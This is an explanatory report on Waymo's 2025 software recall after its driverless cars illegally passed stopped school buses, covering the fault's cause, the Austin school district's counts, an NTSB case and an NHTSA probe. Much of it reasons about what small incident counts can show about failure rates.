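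Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with NHTSA in December 2025. Its software had long included features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. On August 20, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way.

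This is an example of entanglement, because the fault appeared when one component passed its results to the other. The older features had not caused this behaviour before, and engineers who tested the new prediction method alone might have found nothing wrong.

Waymo dates the first known case to September 22. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On October 30, the company decided to issue a fix before its next regular release, and it installed the fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. The later recall required no further change to the cars.

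Waymo says it validated the fix before installing it, but the recall report does not describe the tests. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, but no collisions.

Local counts suggest that the fault described in the recall report may not explain every violation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents in Atlanta since May. Any before August 20 must have had another cause. Austin ISD (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations between the start of the school year and November 20.

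The district complained that five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place. But the installation took until November 17, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. Testing the repair would require knowing which version the car was running during each incident.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads for several hours on school mornings and afternoons. Like a broad output filter, this would have prevented the failure during those hours without anyone having to find its cause, but it would also have blocked many harmless trips. Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its recent software fixes were sufficient.

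### After the fix

In December, the district offered its buses and a parking lot for further tests. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session and he supplied seven buses of different makes. He said two or three more violations followed. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin, quoted in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo described the session as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions" and said it was reviewing what it had learned.

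Such a session can produce useful examples, but it is too short to establish that failures are rare. If each car passed a bus every two minutes, the two cars would make 240 passes in four hours. If they made no errors, that would show only that the failure rate under those conditions was below about 1.25%. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo as saying that its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, so even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean several violations a week.

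By mid-January, the district's count had reached 24, five more than on November 20. Waymo said that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The district had earlier calculated an average of 1.5 violations a week. School was in session for about five weeks between November 20 and mid-January, so the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations. Even at that rate, there would be five or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance, so the Austin count is weak evidence of an improvement.

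One of the later violations, on January 12, 2026, differed from the fault in the recall report. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. It then messaged a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the cars, to ask whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

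A correct answer would probably have kept the car in place, so the wrong answer is one plausible cause. The car might also have avoided the violation if its software had recognised the signals without asking, or had required a second opinion before driving on. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause in its March 2026 account.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The regulator said most of the school bus incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026".

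Both statements should include the number of encounters. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the 12 months after it. Most would then have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.25. The regulator's statement shows that the fix did not end the violations, but not whether they became rarer.

Waymo's claim covers only violations that led to a citation, and schools were closed for part of the period. All of Austin's school buses have cameras that record passing cars, but a car that passes a bus without a camera may never be reported. If Waymo's cars had met 10,000 buses with cameras since March, and every violation would have led to a citation, zero citations would put the violation rate below about 3 in 10,000. Waymo's statement did not include the number of such encounters.

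The public record also does not show whether Waymo trained its software on the data from December, or whether the August change to the predictions involved new weights, new code or both. The cause of the later incidents has not been established, and NHTSA says its query will try to determine it. If the old fault survived in some situations, the November fix needs to cover more of them. If the software has trouble recognising unfamiliar patterns of lights, examples like those from the parking lot could help. If remote assistants gave wrong answers, Waymo would need to change what they see, how it trains them or how much authority their answers have.
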